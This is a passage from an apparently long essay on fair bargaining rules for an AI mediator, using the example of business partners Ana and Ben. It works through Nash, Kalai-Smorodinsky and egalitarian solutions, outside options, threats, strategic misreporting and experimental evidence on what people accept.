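The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed another answer in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He advises accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the deal you consider fair.

In his example, two players get 8 each if they fail to cooperate, and you think the fair result is 12 each. The other player sincerely thinks it is 11 for you and 13 for them. If you accept that split, you give everyone you deal with a reason to adopt a self-serving idea of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for them, because the other player then gets less than the 12 you would have agreed to and gains nothing from their idea of fairness. They can accept for the same reason, since you get less than the 11 they thought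 you deserved, and both of you still get more than 8.

To apply this to Ana and Ben, suppose Ana thinks equal gains are fair, which means (73.3, 53.3). Ben thinks his points should count for half as much as hers, so he considers (58.3, 66.7) fair. Yudkowsky suggests that each party draw up a list of deals that get steadily worse for both, starting from the one it considers fair. Let's say that Ana will give up 5 points for every point that Ben also loses, measured from her fair deal. If u₁ is her score and u₂ is his, she will accept deals where

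u₂ ≤ 53.3 − (73.3 − u₁)/5.

Ben uses the same ratio, so he will accept deals where

u₁ ≤ 58.3 − (66.7 − u₂)/5.

The best deal that meets both conditions is about (54.9, 49.7), which is much better for both partners than going to court. The table compares it with a simple average of the two fair deals and also shows a case in which Ben exaggerates.

| What Ben says is fair | Average of the two ideas | Yudkowsky's scheme |
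|---|---|---|
| (73.3, 53.3), the same as Ana | (73.3, 53.3) | (73.3, 53.3) |
| (58.3, 66.7) | (65.8, 60) | (54.9, 49.7) |
| (50, 71.4) | (61.7, 62.4) | (45.3, 47.7) |

With averaging, Ben's score rises from 53.3 to 62.4 as his idea of fairness becomes more self-serving. Under Yudkowsky's scheme it falls to 47.7.

This protection leaves Ana about 15 points and Ben about 10 points worse off at (54.9, 49.7) than they would be at (70, 60). In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each party gets exactly what the other thinks it deserves, here (58.3, 53.3). Each party's claim then affects only what the other receives, so neither can gain by exaggerating. But neither loses by exaggerating either, so Ben could cut Ana's share out of spite or threaten to do so. Another commenter therefore preferred to keep at least a small penalty. A larger penalty deters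 exaggeration better but wastes more when the disagreement is honest.

Yudkowsky assumes that each party already has a "magical" definition of fairness, and his scheme covers only how to act on it. He also warns that the penalty has to account for the other side's alternatives, since it doesn't hurt someone who can get the same terms elsewhere.

Once Ana and Ben have agreed on (54.9, 49.7), both can see that they are wasting value, and any competent mediator would offer to help them recover it. If Ben expects this from the start, the threat of waste won't restrain him. The scheme seems better suited to software agents that can commit themselves in advance, the setting Yudkowsky had in mind, than to two people working with a mediator.

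### What people agree to

In early experiments, people left to choose a division strongly favoured equal money. Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen (1974) had pairs divide chips that were worth twice as much to one person as to the other, and the pairs split them so that both earned the same amount. This contradicts scale invariance, under which the exchange rate for one person's chips shouldn't affect how many chips that person gets.

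*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 210 people in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens, whose eggs earned real money, and could chat and exchange offers freely. The 12 situations varied in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how many hens each person would get without a deal, and whether one of them paid a tax on high earnings.

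About 86% of pairs reached a deal, and 99% of the deals divided all the hens. When their positions were identical, 90 of the 105 pairs took 75 hens each. When one person's hens laid two eggs and the other's laid one, most pairs gave 50 hens to the first person and 100 to the second, so that both earned 100. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would still have given each person 75 hens, and the egalitarian solution would have given 60 to the first and 90 to the second.

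Nash's most criticised condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, matched the results fairly well. A tax that ruled out only deals people weren't choosing anyway had no significant effect on their earnings. When the tax ruled out the usual deal, the taxed person earned less, which is consistent with monotonicity.

Navarro and Veszteg then compared the deals with several rules. One of these, "deal-me-out", gives both people equal payoffs unless one of them would get more than an equal share without a deal. In that case, that person gets exactly their no-deal payoff, and the other gets the rest.

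| Rule | Deals that matched it exactly | Average distance from the deals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some deals fit more than one rule. Equal payoffs were the most common result but had the largest average distance of these five rules, mainly because people moved away from them when one person had much more to fall back on. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the hens and taxes with plain tokens.

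So the two classic scale-invariant rules predict these deals poorly. That is a bigger problem for anyone who defends them as descriptions of how people bargain than for a mediator. Everyone in the experiment could see both people's earnings in the same currency, whereas Ana and Ben have only points. The researchers also assigned the positions at random, which probably made equal payoffs more attractive than they would be to partners who had built a business together.

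### Choosing a rule in advance

Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, came closer to testing the idea of letting the parties choose. They asked 114 students to pick a division rule before they knew their own positions. The students then did a tedious computer task, and the better performer in each pair received a larger endowment. Both endowments went into a shared pot, which grew, and the pair had to divide it. If one person had put in 400 and the other 100, and the pot had grown to 2,000, the three rules on offer would have given:

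| Rule | Larger contributor | Smaller contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gain | 1,150 | 850 |
| Proportional division | 1,600 | 400 |

The researchers expected most people to pick proportional division, but equal gain was the most popular rule, both before people negotiated and in the deals they reached. When the parties are dividing a fixed sum of money, the equal-gain, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are the same, so the result supports counting gains from the disagreement point but can't help a mediator choose among the three.

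When two people who had picked the same rule met, they could apply it or negotiate instead. Pham and colleagues report that 74% of people chose to apply their rule, but either person could force a negotiation, so 48% of these pairs ended up bargaining. People were more likely to abandon a rule once they saw that it would cost them money. Those who backed out were typically large contributors who had picked equal division and small contributors who had picked proportional division.

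A mediator should expect the same from Ana and Ben if they choose a rule before seeing its results. It could ask them to commit to the outcome, but then it would be acting more like an arbitrator. The Model Standards allow a mediator to take on another role only after explaining the change and getting the parties' consent.

### Knowledge, acceptance and fairness

What people accept also depends on what they know about each other. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf (1979) had pairs bargain over lottery tickets that gave each person a chance at a different prize. When people knew only their own prize, they tended to split the tickets equally. When they knew both prizes, they gave more tickets to the person with the smaller prize, which brought their expected winnings closer together.

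An AI mediator that interviews people privately controls much of this knowledge. If Ana and Ben never see each other's forms, they may think it fair to split each asset in half. If they do see the forms, they may favor equal scores, which would give them 63.6 points each. Ana would then get 6.4 points less than under the Nash solution, even though neither partner's general view of fairness had changed. The Model Standards forbid a mediator to pass on what a party has said in private without that party's consent, so Ana and Ben should decide what to share, preferably after the mediator has explained how sharing it might affect the deal.

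People can also accept a deal because they are tired, short of money or badly informed, so their agreement doesn't prove that the deal is fair. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, tried to get around this by asking people who had nothing to gain how a bundle of goods should be divided between two others. In one version, the recipients needed a vitamin in the fruit they were sharing, and most respondents chose the division that gave both the same amount of the vitamin. In another, similar numbers represented how much the recipients liked the fruit, and only a minority chose that division.

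Yaari and Bar-Hillel treat such judgements as evidence against which to test a rule, although they accept that a good enough theory may eventually justify rejecting some of them. Their comparison of needs and tastes is awkward for all four of the mediator's candidate rules. If Ana gives the contracts 70 points because she can't pay her rent without them, the rules treat her the same as if she gave them 70 points because she enjoyed the work. She and Ben can tell the difference, so the mediator should ask them why they gave the points they did before it proposes a rule.

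## When one party can afford to walk away

Ana has so far expected 30 points from court and Ben 10. Suppose a judge in a similar case now favours the partner who brought in the clients, and Ana raises her estimate to 50. For simplicity, Ben's stays at 10. The business hasn't changed, and neither has what the partners want from it, but three of the four rules now give Ana a better deal:

| Rule | Court worth 30 to Ana | Court worth 50 to Ana |
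|---|---|---|
| Split the difference | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Nash | (70, 60) | (72.5, 55) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (71.7, 56.7) | (76.7, 46.5) |
| Egalitarian | (73.3, 53.3) | (80, 40) |

Halving both assets ignores what the parties expect to get in court. Ana would get exactly what she expects from a judge, so she may well refuse.

The egalitarian solution responds most. At the old egalitarian deal, Ana's gain over court would drop from 43.3 points to 23.3, while Ben's would stay at 43.3. Each extra point for Ana takes 2 from Ben, which narrows the gap between their gains by 3. Closing the 20-point gap therefore gives her 6.7 more points and him 13.3 fewer.

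The Nash deal stays at the corner of the frontier, (70, 60), for longer. One more point for Ana would reduce Ben's gain by 4%, so the deal doesn't move until a point is worth more than 4% of her gain. That happens when her gain at the corner falls below 25, which means court is worth more than 45 to her. The first 15 points of improvement in her court option therefore change nothing, and the Nash solution raises her payoff by half of the remaining 5. An honest mistake about Ana's prospects would often do no harm under this rule, because she gets 70 points if court is worth anything from 0 to 45 to her.

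The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution comes between the two. Ana's ideal payoff is still 95, but Ben's falls from 82.9 to 71.4, because he now has to leave her at least 50.

When two people divide a sum of money that both value linearly, all three solutions raise a party's settlement by exactly half of any increase in what that party expects to get without a deal. If the designer's expected result in court rises from 4,000 to 5,000, her settlement rises from 5,500 to 6,000.

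### A floor or a starting point

These calculations treat court as the disagreement point. That is right if a trial date is set and a judge will divide the business unless the partners settle first. A signed contract that stays in force until both parties agree to change it is also a disagreement point. But if nobody has filed a claim, court is an outside option, because failing to agree leaves the company frozen unless one of the partners chooses to go to court.

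Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, criticised economists for treating what a party gets by leaving as the same thing as what it gets while talks remain deadlocked. They argued that an outside option should have no effect on a deal unless a party would otherwise leave. Suppose two equally patient people take turns proposing how to divide $100, and would settle at about $50 each. Now suppose one of them can leave at any time and collect $30 elsewhere. A threat to leave isn't believable, because staying is worth $50, so the other person has no reason to offer more. If the option rises to $60, the threat becomes believable, and the other person offers $60, just enough to prevent them from leaving, and keeps $40.

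The option sets a minimum for what that person gets. The conventional method treats it as the disagreement point instead, which would give the person $65 with an option of $30 and $80 with an option of $60. Binmore and colleagues compared the two predictions in an experiment, and the one that treats the option as a minimum performed well against the conventional one.

Suppose a frozen company is worth nothing to Ana or Ben, so the disagreement point is (0, 0), and going to court would give them floors of 30 and 10. The Nash deal is still (70, 60). Each partner's ideal payoff is now 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both give (63.6, 63.6). All these payoffs are above the floors, so the option of going to court has no effect. This would still be true if Ana's floor were 50. The mediator would need to improve the equal deal for her only if her floor rose above 63.6.

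With court worth 50 to Ana, the egalitarian solution gives her 80 points if court is the disagreement point and 63.6 if it is only a floor. That gap is larger than the gap between any two of these three rules, whichever way court is treated. A mediator should therefore ask early what will happen if nobody acts for the next six months. The answer may be a mixture. In the game where each refusal brought a 10% risk that the talks would collapse, court was the disagreement point because the partners could end up there without choosing to.

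Some evidence for the floor comes from agreements that no court will enforce. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) gives the example of a hospital that pays for a doctor's training, which makes it easier for the doctor to leave for a better job. The two may have an understanding about the doctor's future wage, but either could break it. The paper tests two versions of equal gains and two of deal-me-out, which treats the no-deal payoff as a floor under equal payoffs. One version of deal-me-out clearly performed best. It requires that both people still come out ahead after allowing for the effort of resisting the temptation to cheat. This evidence is only indirect, because most mediated settlements are binding contracts.

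### How far people use their advantage

When the parties are dividing money and face a true disagreement point, each extra dollar in one person's no-deal payoff should move 50 cents of the total to that person, but people respond much less. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had pairs divide a sum of money, with no-deal payoffs set at random between 5% and 45% of the total. Both people knew all the figures. When they could exchange offers freely, each extra dollar moved about 30 cents, or 60% of the predicted amount. When each person made a single demand without seeing the other's, it moved about 40% of the predicted amount. Anbarci and Feltovich show that risk aversion can't explain the weak response, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can.

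Perhaps people hesitate to use an advantage that they got by luck. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), students at the University of Aberdeen earned their no-deal payoffs by turning strings of letters into numbers for five minutes, at 15p a string. Each pair then had £10 to divide. Some students got shorter strings without knowing it, so in about a quarter of the pairs one person had earned more than £5 and would lose money by accepting an even split. The table shows how strongly the agreed deals responded to the no-deal payoffs, as a share of the predicted response:

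| | Nobody had earned more than £5 | One person had earned more than £5 |
|---|---|---|
| One demand each | 25% | 72% |
| Two minutes of free offers | 68% | 87% |

The option of an even split seems to keep people from fully using their bargaining advantage, as long as both can afford to accept it. When people could make offers freely, 42% of deals were even splits if nobody had earned more than £5, compared with 8% if somebody had. In the latter case, the researchers couldn't rule out that people responded as fully as predicted.

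Navarro and Veszteg found a limit to what people will give up for equality. In five of their 12 situations with the imaginary hens, equal payoffs would have left one person worse off than no deal. About 32% of deals were still equal when that person's loss was 17% of the no-deal payoff, about 19% when it was 44%, and none when it was 62%.

The person in the weaker position can also block a deal. In the same experiment, the odds of reaching agreement were about 40% lower when equal earnings would have left one person with less than their no-deal payoff. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker person refused to earn less than the stronger one, even though the stronger one had opened with an offer better for both than no deal. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) also reports that players without an outside option demanded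 more than theory predicted, and that players with one seemed to expect this. So a mediator can lose a deal by giving the stronger party either too much or too little.

People may respond even less to a bargaining advantage when they meet in person. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one person in each pair could take about 80% of the money without an agreement. Many pairs, sitting face to face, still split the money equally. In a later version, people used their advantage only when they had won it in a game of skill and the instructions made clear that using it was acceptable, and the instructions mattered more than the game. An AI mediator that tells Ana how strong her position is may therefore also encourage her to use it.

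### What a strong position is owed

The practical reason to take outside options into account is that the stronger party will otherwise leave, and the weaker party may lose the most. Suppose court were worth 65 points to Ana and the mediator insisted on (63.6, 63.6). Ana would go to court, and Ben would get 10 points instead of the 60 he could have had at (70, 60).

There is also a moral case for letting each party keep what they could get without a deal. In Nalebuff's example, Bharat could earn $400 in interest without Anju's help, and it is hard to see why he should give up any of it to make a deal with her. The same argument largely applies to Ana if court is worth 50 to her because the law recognises her work in finding the clients.

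But court could also be worth 50 to Ana if the law were the same as before and her wealthy brother had offered to pay her lawyers. The figures in the first table wouldn't change, so Ben would lose between 5 and 13 points under the three classic solutions because Ana's family is richer than his.

The designer's dispute shows exactly how the cost of going to court affects a settlement. Let J be the judgment that both parties expect, c₁ the designer's cost of going to court and c₂ the client's. She will accept anything above J − c₁ and he will pay anything below J + c₂, so the midpoint is

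J + (c₂ − c₁)/2.

If J is 6,000, her costs are 2,000 and his are 1,000, this gives 5,500, as all three solutions did. She receives 500 less than a court would award, because suing costs her 1,000 more than it costs him.

When such an advantage becomes unfair, if it does at all, is also an open question in labour and contract law. Nicholas and Rai, in *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?*, point out that the legal debate rests on the assumption that a gap in bargaining power can be both efficient and unfair, which is plausible but had not been tested empirically.

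If court is worth 50 to Ana, she would do at least as well under any deal on the frontier from (50, 71.4) to (95, 10). Her ability to leave is therefore a practical reason to rule out deals that give her less than 50, but not a reason to propose 80 instead of 63.6. To justify 80, the mediator needs the moral claim that the partners should share equally whatever they gain over court. That claim is convincing if Ana's 50 points reflect something she is owed, but much less so if they reflect her brother's money.

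### Threats

A party can also strengthen its position by making the other side's position worse. Suppose the client can drag the case out, which would add 2,000 to the designer's costs and 500 to his own. Court would then be worth 2,000 to her and would cost him 7,500, so the midpoint would fall from 5,500 to 4,750. If she believes he would do this and they settle, he saves 750 and never spends the 500.

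Nash analysed this problem in 1953. In his model, as Dufwenberg and colleagues describe it, each party announces a threat before the talks begin, and an umpire forces both to carry out their threats if they fail to agree. The threats determine the disagreement point, so each party chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal. The umpire is an important assumption because carrying out the threat would cost the client money, and without an umpire he might back down when the talks failed.

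Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a simple formula for two parties who can compensate each other in money. Let a and b be the parties' payoffs, which depend on what each of them does. The first party receives

½ max(a + b) + ½ v,

and the second receives

½ max(a + b) − ½ v.

The first term is half of the most the two parties could earn together. The number v is the outcome of an imaginary contest in which the first party tries to maximize a − b and the second tries to minimize it. Kalai and Kalai call this solution the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value".

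In one of their examples, one player can either do nothing, which leaves both players with $0, or make a sacrifice that costs her $1 and gives the other player $3. The most they can earn together is $2. In the contest she would do nothing, because the sacrifice would put her $4 behind, so v is zero. Each player should therefore end up with $1, so she makes the sacrifice and the other player pays her $2.

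The client gains from his threat under the same formula. A settlement only moves money from him to the designer, so the largest total payoff is zero. Her payoff minus his is 4,000 + 7,000 = 11,000 in an ordinary court case, and 2,000 + 7,500 = 9,500 if he drags the case out. He would choose to drag it out, so v is 9,500, and under the coco value he pays her half of that, which is the same 4,750 as before. A threat like this benefits the person making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

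Kalai and Kalai propose the coco value mainly for arbitrators, and derive it from conditions of efficiency, fairness and stability. They also show that several earlier solutions with threats, including those of Nash and Raiffa, give the same result when the parties can pay each other. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman extend this work to larger groups and describe their own value as a measure of what each player's position is worth economically. It seems better to think of the coco value this way too. It would help an investor decide what to pay for the client's side of the lawsuit, but it doesn't show that the client deserves to profit from his power to run up the designer's bills.

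Ana and Ben have no cash to pay each other, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but a threat can still help the party who makes it. If Ana threatened to fight over every document in the original dispute, the value of court would fall from 30 to 25 for her and from 10 to 0 for Ben. The egalitarian deal would move from (73.3, 53.3) to (75, 50), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal from (71.7, 56.7) to (72.7, 54.5). Ana gains under both, even though the threat worsens her own prospects in court. The Nash deal would stay at (70, 60) because it is at the corner, but in a dispute over money, the Nash solution would reward the threat too.

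### What a mediator can do about it

A mediator could measure gains from what a court would award, before subtracting legal costs. In the designer's case, it would propose the expected judgment of 6,000, and each party would save its own legal costs. Suppose also that Ana and Ben both expect a judge to halve each asset, and that court is worth only 30 to her and 10 to him because of fees and delay. If the mediator measures gains from (50, 50), the Nash deal is (68.8, 60.7), the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal is (65, 62.9) and the egalitarian deal is (63.6, 63.6). Ana no longer gains from being better able to bear the fees and delay, and neither partner can gain by threatening to increase them.

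If the parties agree on what a court would decide, both should find these proposals acceptable, because going to court would leave each of them with that result, minus costs. If they disagree, one may refuse. For example, a designer who expects to win 9,000 and keep 7,000 after costs will turn down 6,000 unless the mediator persuades her that she is too optimistic.

This remedy is least effective where power is most unequal. If the designer can't afford to sue, the client's alternative to a settlement is to pay nothing, and he can refuse to pay 6,000 however good her claim is. The mediator can tell him what a court would probably award but can't make him pay. Some outside options, such as an offer from another buyer or employer, also have no legal entitlement behind them.

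A mediator could also disregard outside options that a party has created only for leverage. Morita and Servátka (2014) ran an experiment in which a seller could invest in an outside option to improve his bargaining position with a buyer. Standard theory predicts that this investment will make him better off. The researchers expected that buyers might see it as opportunistic and become less considerate towards him, and the results broadly supported this. A mediator that gave full weight to such an option could therefore lose the buyer's cooperation.

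The mediator can more safely ignore an option when using it would not benefit the person who holds it. Dragging out the case would cost the client who threatens it 7,500 in total, so he should still prefer a 5,500 settlement that ignores the threat. But the seller can sell to his second buyer, and will if the mediator proposes less than that buyer would pay, even if he found the buyer purely for leverage.

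That suggests treating genuine alternatives as floors. The mediator would first work out a deal that ignores those alternatives, then improve it for any party who would otherwise leave. It should offer slightly more than the floor, because a party who gets exactly what it could get elsewhere has no reason to sign. In Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, 79% of deals gave both people more than their no-deal payoffs, while only about 6% gave at least one person exactly that payoff and neither person less. If court were worth 80 points to Ana, the mediator might propose 82 for her, which would still leave Ben with 36 points instead of 10.

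Under this approach, the mediator needs to know exactly how well Ana would do in court only if her floor is high enough to affect the deal. But once she realises that a high enough floor will improve her terms, she has a reason to exaggerate it.

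## When parties misreport what they want

Parties can lie about what they want as well as about their court values. Suppose Ben finds out that Ana gave the contracts 70 points and the software 30. His true weights are 40 and 60, but he reports 65 and 35 to make giving up the contracts look like a bigger sacrifice than it is. Both report their court values truthfully, 30 for Ana and 10 for Ben.

On these reports, Ana still cares more about the contracts, relative to the software, than Ben does, so the contracts should go to her first. If she gets a share x of them and no software, she gains 70x − 30. Ben appears to gain 65(1 − x) + 35 − 10, or 90 − 65x. The Nash solution maximises

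(70x − 30)(90 − 65x).

The product stops rising when 70(90 − 65x) = 65(70x − 30), which gives 9,100x = 8,250 and x ≈ 0.907. Giving Ana any software as well would lower the product, so Ben keeps all the software and about 9% of the contracts. That is worth 60 + 40 × 0.093 = 63.7 points to him by his true weights, up from 60.

| Rule | Honest reports (Ana, Ben) | Ben reports 65 and 35 (true points) |
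|---|---|---|
| Split the difference | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Nash | (70, 60) | (63.5, 63.7) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (71.7, 56.7) | (62, 64.6) |
| Egalitarian | (73.3, 53.3) | (62.2, 64.4) |

Ben's lie has no effect if the mediator halves both assets, which can be done without looking at the forms. But even Ana, whom the lie hurts under the other three rules, would prefer any of them with Ben lying to an even split.

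The table seems to show that the Nash solution is the hardest to cheat and the egalitarian solution the easiest, but one example is not a ranking. Ben's most profitable lie on this form is to copy Ana's weights almost exactly, reporting just under 70 for the contracts. The frontier then looks almost straight, and all three rules split the apparent gain of 60 points equally. Ana gets 60 points and Ben's true score is about 65.7. If Ana is the liar, she should copy Ben's weights in the same way, and her true score approaches 80 under all three rules. Since the liar ends up in the same place each time, the profit from lying depends only on how well that person would have done by being honest:

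| Rule | Ben's profit from his best lie | Ana's profit from her best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5.7 | 10 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 9 | 8.3 |
| Egalitarian | 12.4 | 6.7 |

One advantage of the Nash solution here is that small lies don't change the deal. If Ben reports 50 and 50, the Nash deal stays at the corner of the frontier, while he gains about 4 points under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 7 under the egalitarian solution. He has to report more than 57 for the contracts before the Nash deal moves. In a dispute with a smoothly curved frontier, even small lies could move it.

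### What a well-informed liar can take

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Lying in negotiations* that every bargaining solution is "maximally vulnerable to lying". Suppose Ana is honest and Ben knows her utilities. Armstrong calls an outcome admissible if the rule would choose it for Ana and some possible partner. His proof is that Ben can pick his favourite admissible outcome and claim to have the preferences that lead to it. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, Armstrong says, the admissible outcomes are all those that both parties prefer to disagreement.

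Ben gained less than this in the example because he could change only two weights, which had to add up to 100. He does far better if he can also lie about how much court is worth to him. Suppose he gives his true weights but says that court is worth 82 points. Then the only deals that seem better than court for both partners give Ana between 30 and 31.5 points. The Nash solution picks the middle of that range, and Ben gets 82.4 points, almost his ideal payoff.

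Fixing the disagreement point at some objective value doesn't help much, according to Armstrong, because a liar can still choose among the outcomes that remain admissible. If Ben can describe his preferences however he likes, he can claim to hate every deal except the one he wants. This is an argument for having parties report their preferences on short, rigid forms. An LLM that interviews Ben at length will understand his situation better if he is honest, but it also gives him more ways to lie.

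Armstrong points out that a rule can satisfy the theorem without rewarding lies. Suppose a coin toss decides which partner dictates the outcome. Ben's report affects the outcome only if he wins, and then he does best by telling the truth. But the winner would take the whole business, so the toss is worth 50 points to each partner on average, which is no more than they would get by halving the assets. Armstrong suspects that only variants of this procedure remove the incentive to lie, and that the more a rule allows the parties to gain from trade, the more vulnerable it makes them to lying.

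Armstrong suggests four remedies. The first, which he calls "the counsel of despair", is to use such a rule anyway. Another is to find out what the other side really values from their history, their reactions or, if they are a program, their code. A mediator could check Ben's form against his old emails, though these may not show whether the contracts are worth 40 points to him or 65. Ana could also hide her own preferences, but Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how exploitable a rule is when neither side knows the other's utilities. Lastly, someone who bargains with many different people will struggle to exploit them all with one false set of preferences. This doesn't help Ana, because she and Ben will dissolve their company only once.

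A commenter on the post adds that people who bargain repeatedly can punish a liar later, if only by damaging the liar's reputation. An insurer that brings hundreds of claims to the same mediator is more exposed to this punishment than Ben is.

### When both sides lie

Ben's lie worked because Ana was honest. Suppose instead that each partner copies the other's weights, expecting the other to tell the truth. Ana reports 41 for the contracts and 59 for the software, and Ben reports 69 and 31. The mediator concludes that Ana wants the software more than Ben does. Under the Nash solution, she gets all of it and 7% of the contracts. By their true weights, Ana scores about 35 and Ben about 37, and both would have scored higher if they had split everything in half.

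Lying by both sides is less harmful when they are dividing a single good such as money. Everyone knows that each person wants more of it, so they can lie only about how they feel about risk. The Nash solution gives less to the more cautious party, so each has a reason to seem bold. Crawford and Varian (1979) studied this case in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. According to the summary in Gómez (2003), *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, each party does best to claim to be as little averse to risk as the rules allow, whatever the other party does. If nobody may claim to enjoy risk, both say that every dollar is worth the same to them, and they split the money equally. A cautious person who would have received about $33 out of $100 by being honest gets $50 by lying.

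Gómez objects that someone willing to lie has no reason to stop at claiming to be neutral about risk. If the parties can also claim to enjoy risk, neither has a single best lie, and many divisions can be stable. In Gómez's model, a coin toss decides who gets the whole sum if the two claims are too greedy to reconcile. The cautious person values that toss at only $25, and so can end up with anything from $25 to $50. Whoever commits to a claim first can choose the division.

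A mediator can avoid some of these lies by not asking how strongly people feel. Suppose two people must choose a point between 0 and 1. One wants 0, the other wants 1, and each one's loss is the square of the distance from the point they want. If failing to agree would give each of them a loss of 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both choose the midpoint. But if the first person claims that their loss is the distance itself, the Nash solution moves to 0.42 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to 0.38. The method in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* uses only each party's favourite outcome and the direction in which they would like to move from the current proposal. The false claim changes neither, so this method still chooses the midpoint. Ben's lie would still work against such a method, because he lied about which asset he would rather have more of.

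When there are several goods to divide, Sobel (1981) showed in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that lying can lead the parties to the outcome of a market in which both start with equal shares and trade at a single price. To see why, suppose that if Ana and Ben fail to agree, each keeps half of both assets, with no court and no fees.

Suppose Ben reports 50 points for each asset. According to that report, he loses from any trade in which he gives up a larger share of one asset than he gets of the other. A rule that never leaves anyone worse off than disagreement therefore can't give Ana anything better than an even swap, whatever she reports. Her best even swap is her half of the software for his half of the contracts, which brings her to 70 points. If she also reports 50 and 50, Ben can't do better than an even swap either, and the same trade is his best one. Neither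 can gain by changing their report, so the false reports are an equilibrium, and the partners end up at (70, 60).

Given these reports, the mediator sees no joint gains, because every even swap looks exactly as good as no deal. In the model, each party also names the deal it wants, which breaks the tie.

Sobel's result covers a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2002) extends it to all efficient rules that leave nobody below the disagreement point. In a dispute like Ana and Ben's, these include the egalitarian solution. So if both parties lie skilfully, the mediator's choice among the three solutions matters much less than it seems to when they are honest.

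That doesn't settle the division, because an even swap is only one possible rate of exchange. The partners' lies are also in equilibrium if both report 40 and 60, both report 70 and 30, or both report the same pair anywhere in between, and the outcomes run from (75, 50) to (50, 71.4). With honest reports and the same starting point, Ana would get 63.6 points under the egalitarian solution and 68.8 under Nash. The rate the partners come to expect could therefore affect her more than the mediator's rule does.

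These results also depend on strong assumptions. Everyone must know what each party will own if the talks fail, and nobody may claim to enjoy risk. The market outcome is guaranteed only in equilibria where the reports are linear, meaning that each extra share of an asset adds the same number of points. Gómez notes that Sobel found other equilibria without this property. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could restrict people to linear reports, as a 100-point form does. Kıbrıs also warns that the conclusions may change dramatically if the parties are in several negotiations at once.

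The hardest assumption to accept is that each party correctly anticipates the other's lie. Traders who meet every week might learn to do this, but two people ending a partnership get one attempt and could easily end up closer to (35, 37) than to (70, 60).

### False outside options

In the dispute over the unpaid invoice, the designer can raise her settlement from 5,500 to 6,000 by claiming that court is worth 5,000 to her when it is really worth 4,000. Under all three classic solutions, the false figure changes the settlement exactly as a true one would. The client can then bring the settlement back to 5,500 by claiming that court would cost him 6,000 when it would really cost him 7,000.

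If both parties exaggerate modestly, the effects cancel out, but larger exaggerations can prevent a settlement. If she claims she will accept no less than 6,500 and he claims he will pay no more than 5,500, no deal seems acceptable to both, so they go to court and lose the 3,000 they could have shared. How much each party should exaggerate depends on what each believes about the other.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked this out in 1983 for a simple procedure. Each side privately submits a number, and if the client's is at least as high as the designer's, they settle halfway between the two. Suppose each side knows its own prospects in court but thinks the other's true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000. In the best-known equilibrium, the designer's claims are spread evenly between 2,500 and about 9,167. Let v be what court would really cost the client and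 b the number he submits. Raising b slightly wins him a few more settlements, each worth v − b to him. But it also adds half of the increase to the price of every settlement he would have reached anyway, which are those where she claims between 2,500 and b. The two effects balance when

v − b = (b − 2,500)/2.

With v at 7,000, he submits 5,500. By the same reasoning, she claims about 5,167 instead of 4,000, and they settle at 5,333. If court were worth 5,000 to her, she would claim 5,833 and they would go to court, although settling would have saved them a combined 2,000.

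In general, the two sides settle only if their true figures are at least 2,500 apart. About 44% of mutually beneficial settlements fail to happen, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the procedure still captures about 84% of the possible gains.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no other procedure can do better in this setting. They also proved, more generally, that if it is uncertain whether any mutually beneficial deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every such deal without money from outside. Suppose a mediator wants both sides to tell the truth and to settle whenever a deal would benefit them both. The client will understate his figure if it affects what he pays, so the mediator has to charge him 4,000, the least the designer would accept. For the same reason, it has to pay her 7,000, the most he would pay. Somebody else must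 supply the missing 3,000. Charging the parties a fee in advance could recover part of such subsidies, but never all of them without driving some people away.

A mediator can get honest answers more simply by naming a figure that doesn't depend on what the parties say, such as 5,000, and asking each for a final yes or no. Neither party can improve the terms by lying. With the same beliefs about the two sides, this method captures 75% of the possible gains, so the mediator gives up 9 percentage points for honesty and simplicity. A human mediator's proposal works much the same way, as long as the figure doesn't depend on what the parties have said about their limits.

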